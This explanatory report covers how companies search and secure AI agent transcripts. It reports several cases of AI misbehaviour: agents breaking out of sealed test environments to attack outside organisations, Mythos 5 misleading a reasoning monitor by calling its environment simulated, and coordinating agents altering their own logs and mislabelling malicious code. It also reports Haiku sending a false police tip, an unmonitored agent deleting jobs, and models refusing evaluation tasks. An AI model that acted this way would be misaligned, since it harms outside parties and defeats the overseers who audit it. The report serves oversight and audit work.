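| Group | Runs | Runs read | Violations found | Weight of each run read | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0, with an upper limit of about 2,970 |

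The flagged runs contain an estimated 50 × 20 = 1,000 violations, give or take about 260 for sampling error. Among the 990,000 unflagged runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is 2,970 violations. The best estimate of the total is therefore 1,000, all caught by the classifier, but the true figure could be nearly 4,000, with only about a quarter caught.

If the company had lost track of which runs the classifier flagged, it would have known only that reviewers found 50 violations in 1,500 runs. Scaling that rate up to a million runs would give an estimate of more than 33,000 violations.

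The table also helps the company decide what to read next. Reading the remaining 9,500 flagged runs would find about 950 more violations and give an exact count for that group, but the unflagged runs could still contain as many as 2,970. If reviewers instead read 9,500 more unflagged runs and found no violations, that upper limit would fall to about 280. The company should read flagged runs if it wants to fix individual violations, and unflagged runs if it wants to know how well its classifier works.

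### How AI readers search records

Companies increasingly use language models to find violations, which is a different task from estimating how many exist. Usually, a filter that needs less computation first checks every record for something simple, such as a keyword, a web address or an unusual length. A model then reads the records that the filter flags, and people label samples of the results to measure how often the search goes wrong.

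The filter saves money and makes the model's flags more likely to be correct. Suppose a million runs contain 1,000 violations, and a model flags 90% of violations and 1% of harmless runs. If it reads every run, it will flag 900 violations and 9,990 harmless runs, so about one flag in 12 is correct. If a filter first narrows the million runs to 50,000 that include 950 of the violations, the model will flag 855 violations and about 490 harmless runs, so nearly two flags in three are correct.

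However, the filter misses 50 violations, which never reach the model, and the combined search finds 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of all violations. The example is also rather optimistic, because harmless runs that pass a filter tend to resemble violations, so the model would probably misjudge more than 1% of them.

People measure false alarms by labeling a random sample of the runs that the model flagged. They can't estimate misses from flagged runs alone, so they also have to label samples of the runs that the model cleared and of those that the filter dropped.

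This method fails for very rare violations because even a large sample of dropped runs will probably contain none. In that case, a team can plant test cases, such as invented transcripts that contain a break-in. If the search finds all 300 planted cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%. However, real violations may be harder to recognise than the ones a test writer thinks of.

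Human labels contain errors too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises). Human reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the company had used the reviewers' verdicts to score the monitors, the monitors would have seemed less accurate than they were.

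Transcripts can also mislead a model that reads them. After the break-ins by Claude, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them. New monitors that read the chain of thought after a run caught all but the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI, which they would have missed because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions during a run caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

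Running the same monitor twice would help little, since the same text would probably mislead it again. A monitor given only the tool calls and their results would not be exposed to the argument about a simulation, but it would lose the clues that a chain of thought provides about why a model acted. It seems better to use both kinds of monitor and send their disagreements to people.

### AISI's reading of 6,390 transcripts

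AISI's study shows that simpler methods can find a lot. AISI gave nine models 71 cybersecurity challenges of the same hidden-text type as Anthropic's, with ten attempts at each. The models came from two developers, which AISI called A and B, and were released to the public between February 2024 and May 2025. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the challenges at least once. AISI wanted to know whether such scores reflected what the models could do.

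Researchers first read a selection of failed attempts at ten of the challenges. Some models refused outright, while others gave up after a while and asked for help or wrote instructions for the user. The researchers then used software to count how often these patterns occurred.

AISI found the worst problem with the simplest measure, the number of messages in each transcript. About 30% of the transcripts from a model called B4 were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were variations on an apology and refusal, usually sent through the tool for submitting answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the challenges it had refused, and B4's low score understated what it might have achieved.

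A keyword search confirmed the pattern. A stock refusal appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from B5, the same developer's newest model. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts.

For subtler behaviour, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check one message at a time for a particular statement, such as that the task was impossible with the information provided. They had first given it whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. In attempts at ten unsolved challenges, three of developer B's older models wrote that they couldn't continue, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages.

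Asking each such question about 90 failed transcripts cost about £30. At the same rate, asking one question about all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100, or somewhat less because successful transcripts were shorter. A company could afford to ask a few questions about a few thousand transcripts, but not every question about hundreds of millions. Prices have fallen a lot since then, but the number of transcripts has also grown.

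The evidence for refusals is strong because message counts, keywords and human reading all agreed. The percentages from GPT-4.1 are less certain because the researchers spot-checked its answers but didn't measure its error rate, and didn't give it the models' chains of thought. UK AI Security Institute researchers suggested adding a sampling procedure to put statistical bounds on how common each feature was.

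Because the human readers started with failed attempts, they were also unlikely to notice faults in successful ones, such as a model guessing the hidden text. The researchers checked for guessing separately by looking for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, and found none.

### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Such cases are much rarer than refusals. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and found three incidents the next day.

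The review covered 141,006 runs. The three incidents involved six of those runs, four of which attacked the same company. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its report on 30 July, and neither had noticed the attacks. Anthropic had to find the evidence in its own transcripts because no victim had complained.

Anthropic's earlier practice made discovery unlikely. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% chance of including the single run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

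Sampling works far better when the behaviour is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar challenge, and that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. A random sample of ten runs would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine, and 43 runs are few enough for people to examine them all.

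### The transcripts the first search missed

The July search was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across another set of runs with internet access. It scanned them and found the fourth incident, the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission to the company's use of an "agentic search", which it chose because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In an agentic search, AI agents typically decide what to look for and which records to open.

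This appears to have been a coverage gap, because the January transcript existed but wasn't among the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. If an AI reader had reviewed the transcript and judged it harmless, that would have been a reader's error, which a better model, a second opinion or more human labels could correct. Rereading the 141,006 runs would not have uncovered the January incident.

If search agents helped draw up the list of runs for review and one of them left out the January transcript by mistake, nobody who later worked from that list could have sampled it.

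The basis for the July list was risky. Anthropic reviewed runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments had it. It would be safer to build the list from a record that doesn't depend on that belief. For example, a company could compare its transcripts with bills for computing time, which should show every run, or with network logs, which should show every outside connection.

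### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents started by other agents) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

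Anthropic already knew about all four cases when it began the wide search, having found three in July and the fourth in the missed set. It ran the wide search to check whether there were more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly presents the search as the effort required to find the four. The article is stronger on cost, pointing out that reporting duties begin only once a company knows of an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. In this case, about seven months passed between the January break-in and its discovery.

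The wide search greatly reduced the coverage gap, and its first stage looked for evidence of internet access in the transcripts instead of relying on what people believed about the environments. The search is good evidence that Anthropic did not have many similar break-ins, but weaker evidence that it had none.

Finding four known incidents is a small test of a search. If a search has an independent chance $d$ of detecting each incident, it finds all four with probability $d^4$, which is 5% when $d$ is about 0.47. A search that finds all four could therefore still miss roughly half of such incidents. The test may be even weaker than that, because engineers who already know what the four incidents look like can design the search to find them.

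The first-stage filter left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If an agent ran a script that contacted an outside server without printing its address, the transcript might contain no sign that the filter could detect. Random sampling could not settle whether the filter had missed violations. If people read 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts and found none, the rule of three would still allow up to 472,000 violations. To lower that limit to ten, they would have to read about 142 million transcripts. Planting test cases and comparing transcripts with network logs would be more practical.

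The second stage also relied on Claude to judge Claude's transcripts. A model from the same family might accept the same poor excuses, as the monitor did with Mythos 5's talk of a simulation. Publishing human labels for a few thousand of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, including some that Claude had cleared, would help others judge how serious this problem was.

### The October report and the false police tip

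On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on less severe behaviour in its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
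- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that fetches web pages

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic considers the impact of the known cases minimal. Outsiders have limited means of checking that judgement because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

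The best-documented case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model used a form on a Philadelphia police website to write that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

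Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police, who hadn't known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The small impact was partly luck, since it depended on the site's handling of spam and not on Anthropic noticing in time.

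Anthropic did not report this case when it published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September. The search may have excluded the run, or included it and ranked it below the four break-ins. The search was also poorly suited to this kind of fault, because signs of internet access are suspicious in a sealed test but appear in every run of a task that involves browsing the web.

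A search for false submissions would need a broad filter for actions that send information to a real website. A filter that matched only addresses ending in .gov would have missed the police site, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, and a filter based on any list of sensitive addresses could miss a page the model opened through a link shortener. The harness could solve the second problem by logging the final address of each page as well as the one the model requested.

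*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That should also make future searches easier, because a single successful connection to a live website would be enough to trigger a review.

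## How records get lost or altered, and how to detect it

Searches of stored transcripts are reliable only if the software wrote the transcripts correctly and nobody has changed them since. A crash can cut a transcript short, an administrator can edit it, and one wrong setting can stop the software from writing a whole category of records. Cryptography works well for detecting later edits, but to find records that the software never wrote, a company has to compare its log with a source outside it.

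### Hash chains

A log can store a hash beside each record, but that alone gives little protection, because someone who edits the record can also replace its hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the software joins the two pieces of data before hashing them.

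Suppose the coffee shop's log for 4 March has 1,000 records, and record 412 gives the time of the approval for the £180 refund. After the accountant complains, a manager edits record 412 so that the staff member appears to have taken four minutes instead of four seconds, and replaces the record's hash. But the software had used the old hash to compute the hash of record 413, so an auditor who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch at record 413. Deleting a record from the middle of the log or swapping two records breaks the chain in the same way.

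The manager could instead recompute every hash from 412 to 1,000, which would take a computer less than a second. The chain protects the log only if someone outside the manager's control holds a later hash. If the shop's software sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every midnight, the auditor can detect any change made to the 4 March records after that day. Until the hash is sent at the end of 4 March, the manager can still change that day's records undetected. Sending the hash every hour would cut that period to an hour.

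The auditor's copy also exposes missing records at the end of the log. If the manager deletes the last 50 records of the day, every hash in the shortened chain is still correct, but the chain no longer ends with the hash the auditor received.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single record. Suppose the log grows to a million records, and customer 2207 wants to check that record 412 is unchanged. If the auditor holds only the latest hash, the customer has to recompute the chain from record 412 to the end, which requires the text of 999,588 later records, most of them about other customers.

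A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, called the root, is left. Eight records give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. To check record 3, the customer needs only the hash of record 4, the hash that covers records 1 and 2, and the hash that covers records 5 to 8. The customer combines these with the hash of record 3 and compares the result with the auditor's copy of the root.

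Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty hashes are enough for a million records, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes long and contains none of the other customers' text.

An ordinary Merkle tree is much less useful for proving that a record does not exist. To show that it never paid a second refund on order 5512, a shop still has to let an auditor read the whole log.

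### What matching hashes leave open

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a record only after it has entered the log. If the agent sends a refund by a route that the harness doesn't log, all the day's hashes will match even though the refund is missing. If the harness writes "amount check: pass" when the check never ran, the Merkle root will protect that false entry just as it protects the true ones. An auditor can conclude from matching hashes only that nobody has changed the log since the auditor received the last hash.

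Training can also make a chain of thought misleading from the start, in which case a hash chain would only preserve the misleading text. During training, a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks. If the grader can see the model's reasoning, training may reward reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discloses that graders were accidentally given access to the reasoning of several models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, says this affected an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. An unsigned commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), adds that Mythos Preview was noticeably better at concealing illicit behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning.

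### Checking for missing records

Sequence numbers are the simplest check for completeness. If the harness numbers its records and the log goes from 57 to 59, record 58 is missing. The harness should assign the number when the event begins. If the log server instead numbers records as they arrive, a record lost on the way leaves no gap.

Crashes can also cause duplicate numbers. A machine that restarts from a saved copy may reset its counter to an earlier value, so that two different events both get number 58. Keeping the counter on another machine prevents this.

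A log that stops at event 57 is ambiguous, since the agent may have finished or the logging may have failed. The harness can resolve this by writing a closing record with the total number of events. It can also write a short "still running" record every minute, so that engineers notice when the records stop.

Sequence numbers cannot reveal an event that bypassed the harness. To find one, the shop has to reconcile its log with another system's, matching the entries and investigating any that appear in only one log. If the model provider bills the shop for 10 million tokens and the harness logged 9.6 million, the shop has to account for the other 400,000. Matching individual request identifiers is better than comparing totals, because a missing record and a duplicate can cancel out in the totals.

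Bills, payment records and network logs each cover a different kind of gap. Network logs might have led Anthropic sooner to the transcripts its first search missed, since those runs had internet access. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar asked about the network logs of the test environments, and whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, when the company began its review. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered the question about anomalous activity when Casar first asked it in August.

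With two logs, the shop can even estimate how many events are missing from both. If one log contains $n_1$ events, the other contains $n_2$, and $m$ events appear in both, the estimated total is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the harness logs 950 outgoing requests in a day, a network gateway logs 960, and 912 appear in both logs. The gateway logged 912 of the harness's 950 requests, or 96%. If the 960 requests it logged are also 96% of all requests, the total is 1,000. The two logs together contain 998 different requests, so about two are missing from both.

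The estimate assumes that the two logs miss requests independently. An agent that has found a way around the harness may use a route that also avoids the gateway, and then the true total is higher than the estimate. Without this assumption, the shop can calculate only worst-case limits.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

These checks on the shop's own log are unreliable if the agent can edit the log along with its numbers and hashes. Signing each record doesn't help if the signing key is on the agent's machine. A safer design sends each record to another machine before the harness carries out the action, using an account that can add records but can't change or delete them. If the agent takes control of its own machine at 10:30, it can't alter the records already sent, but it now controls the harness that produces the later ones, so an investigator has to check those against other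 systems.

OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in had some protection against tampering. Agents in the test edited log files on their own machines because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR found that these edits did not affect the transcripts it studied, because OpenAI had recorded those by a different mechanism.

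METR found that agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it found were small, obvious tests. It saw no signs of larger ones, but a more sophisticated alteration might leave no trace. A scan by AI readers missed some alterations that METR found in other ways, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

The agents could more easily reach the messages they sent one another. They posted them on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, a store of software packages they all used. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran Artifactory, which probably let them delete or edit messages. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it considers major changes unlikely. It couldn't check what happened on the 19th because it had no transcripts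 from that day. If OpenAI had hashed the board every hour and kept the hashes elsewhere, METR could have checked whether the messages from the attack had changed since.

### One setting that disabled filters and logging

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic, so reviewers received nothing from these platforms.

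A company may have good reasons to turn off blocking, for example so that testers can see how a model answers a dangerous question. Those conversations are among the most important to record. The damage came from using one setting to control both blocking and recording, so turning off blocking also removed the evidence that it was off.

A count of the exchanges the filters had examined would have exposed the fault, because it would have been zero. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends keeping logging on regardless of what happens to blocking. It also suggests that a separate service write a receipt, with the task's identifier and the configuration version, before it lets each request through. The company can then compare incoming and outgoing records. Finally, it suggests feeding the filters known violations at regular intervals. If Anthropic had sent one such test through the feedback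 platforms each day and raised an alarm whenever no flag came back, it could have found the fault within a day instead of eleven months.

Anthropic could review the period afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

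The review covered every conversation, which makes it much stronger evidence than a spot check. But it depended on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful requests, and it could have missed a request that someone spread over several conversations that each looked innocent.

The red-teaming transcripts deserved closer attention because, according to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026. Dangerous questions from such a person would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts in this group. Even if none of the 30 showed misuse, the rule of three allows for misuse in up to about 10% of the group. Anthropic had just scanned 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 transcripts would have added little work.

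The failure also undermined Anthropic's first risk report, which was published in February while the filters were still off and did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which thezvi considers the right worry.

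Outsiders have not checked this part of the August report. METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered only the section named in its title and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. When Anthropic published the August report, the trust that can demand an outside review had not demanded one.

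In another case from the same report, the logs never existed. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent could start other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring. It deleted a large number of other jobs, and people noticed because the jobs had disappeared. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company could not determine exactly what the agent had intended because it had no logs. thezvi thinks the deletion was probably accidental, but a transcript would have been far better evidence. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

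### How investigators got the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much findings can depend on the choice of records. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices during three periods, and OpenAI gave them more data over time.

| Period | Data | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; about 150,000 message-board entries, then the full 1.2 million | Too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
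| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and 1.2 million entries | A better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all, and the same 1.2 million entries | A detailed chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of altered entries |

OpenAI assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as the vulnerabilities the agents used or the address of Hugging Face's website. This method favours agents that took part in the attack directly, and could easily have missed an agent that planned work for others or studied the scorer.

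For the third period, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the transcripts from the test for the location of the main message board and took every match between 7 and 13 July. That produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. METR already had some of them. Anyone with OpenAI's archive could repeat the search and get the same set, which is a considerable advantage over selecting transcripts by judging what looks like an intrusion.

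METR had taken the word PHASEONE, which appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. With the fuller data, the investigators learned in the third period that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. The earlier data included the messages but often not the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, so it was hard to tell who was directing whom.

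METR discovered the altered entries only in the third period. If it had published its findings in early August, readers would not have been warned that some transcripts were inaccurate.

### Rebuilding the missing action times

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the available time and computing power. Without them, investigators could follow one agent's actions in order but could not reliably tell which of two agents had acted first.

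METR estimated when each action happened from clues in the transcripts. Sometimes an agent had run a command that printed the date and time, or had received a web page with a fresh timestamp, often through internet access it should not have had. METR used these as fixed points and spread the other actions evenly between them. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 11:00 at entry 260, METR would place entry 230 at 10:30. This estimate can be wrong if one of the actions in between took much longer than the rest.

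METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which showed that the fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

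METR points out that the 139,000 tests make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster, so each hidden time had close neighbours. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be off by hours. The reconstruction is good enough to show that most agents joined the attack within hours, but it is less reliable for showing which agent invented a technique first. In one case, it dated an altered entry to before the message board existed, which METR believes is a mistake.

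### Tracing 100 messages

METR could not assume that the transcripts covered every agent involved, so it used the message board as a second log. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. In the second period, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three of those. OpenAI traced six in a later, more detailed search. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25%. After allowing for agents that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated the coverage of the first 285 transcripts at roughly 30%.

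METR repeated the test on a new random sample from the larger set. An AI agent traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that produced each one. For another six, it found the likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript had ended early or a crash had erased part of it. It could not identify the author of the last message.

In some of these crashes, the agent's machine and memory went back to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages it had sent but did not remember sending. METR estimates that such resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

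METR concludes that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it because parts are missing. The sample supports the first figure less firmly than METR's wording implies, because with one author missing out of 100, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of messages from agents outside the dataset is about 4.7%.

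This test also cannot detect missing records of agents that never used the board, because OpenAI chose the transcripts for mentioning the board and METR drew its test messages from it. If such an agent attacked Hugging Face, it would be absent from both sets and would not lower the score. METR found that agents also exchanged files elsewhere, including through an outside service, although its scans suggest that these channels carried only a small minority of the communication. To measure activity that left no trace on the board, investigators would need a log that did not depend on it, such as Hugging Face's own record of incoming requests.

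### Errors by AI readers

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Sol scanned the whole set 12 times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from some scans.

Some errors were ordinary. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

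Sol's tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about was harder to correct. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it a temporary network diagnostic. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second AI reader check the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the submission. METR therefore warns that its anecdotes may present the agents too charitably.

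Sol also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. METR did not catch Sol lying about the transcripts, but is not confident that it would have noticed. Having another company's model read the transcripts would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential data.

METR believes a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no human team could have read so much in six days. Findings based on simple counts and text searches, such as the number of messages, are therefore more reliable than findings about what the agents were trying to do.

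The investigators also couldn't re-run the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. It said even its own researchers couldn't use the model. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it left the transcripts as the main evidence of why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI could have allowed supervised runs on an isolated machine instead.

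### The scope of the investigation

OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period for METR to study, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions about the agents and the test. METR lists the topics this scope left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem.

The investigation's dates are the easiest part to criticise, because they excluded the question of why a warning in May did not prevent an attack in July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and after 13 July they compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Casar points out in his letter that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw the unauthorised communication in late May, but more senior people never learned of its significance.

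The agreement also left out three questions that METR itself had proposed in July for investigations of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the terms of the engagement, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

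METR says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. It admits that these concerns influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Speed was another reason for accepting limits on the data. On 3 August, METR proposed that OpenAI provide a much broader set of data, but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the broader set would take substantially longer to assemble.

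METR had fair reasons to accept a narrow investigation, since a company under no obligation to admit outsiders can refuse. But those reasons also gave METR an incentive to avoid offending the company it was investigating. Its best protection against that incentive was its insistence on measuring and describing the gaps. After METR warned in its second draft that the transcripts held only a minority of the attack activity, OpenAI checked and confirmed the estimate, then supplied the larger set.

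## How long to keep records, and who may see them

METR could get a larger set of transcripts from OpenAI in August 2026 only because OpenAI had not yet deleted them. Investigators would like companies to keep every record in full for years, since nobody knows which ones will matter. But those records contain details of people's illnesses and debts, companies' unannounced plans, and sometimes working passwords. The longer a company keeps them, the more a thief could steal or a curious employee could read.

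### The legal minimum and the legal limit

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial regulation already requires them to keep.

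By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits record-keeping. Its principle of data minimisation allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its principle of storage limitation allows the organisation to keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires, with some exceptions for archives, research and statistics. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. A recruiter could probably justify keeping a rejected applicant's CV and assessment until the deadline for a discrimination claim, but not for ten years in case they prove useful.

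The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because a legal duty to keep logs counts as a purpose under the GDPR. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The harder questions are how much personal detail the logs should contain and what justifies keeping them for longer than six months.

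### What OpenAI keeps

Most companies that use a language model rent it, so the provider's terms also affect which records survive. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out the terms for that year. The API in the table is the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model.

| Product | Normal terms in 2025, unless the law required longer |
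|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides what to keep; OpenAI removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period; OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days |
| API | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days |
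| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs |

How long providers keep data also depends on how they use it. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it use the chats for training.

If the coffee shop built its refund agent on OpenAI's ordinary API and kept no log of its own, it would have 30 days to notice a mistake and ask OpenAI for the record. With zero data retention, OpenAI would have no record to provide. A zero-retention contract makes sense for a hospital that keeps good logs itself and doesn't want a second copy elsewhere, but if the hospital keeps no logs, nobody can investigate what the model told its doctors.

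### Incidents that outlive their evidence

Some of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were discovered so late that ordinary deletion rules would have destroyed the evidence. Anthropic still had its transcripts in each of the cases below.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | With deletion after 30 days | With deletion after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Gone on 17 August | Still there |
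| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Gone by early March | Gone by the end of July |

In the January case, a company that kept the transcript for only the AI Act's minimum period would have deleted it shortly before having any reason to look for it.

Investigating an incident also takes time after it is discovered. On 15 and 16 August, METR studied transcripts of the Hugging Face attack dating from 7 to 13 July. Automatic deletion after 30 days would have removed the last of them on 12 August. A company therefore needs a way to stop deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a law firm article by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, recommends building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company without such controls may have to choose between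 losing evidence and keeping everybody's data.

### The order to keep deleted chats

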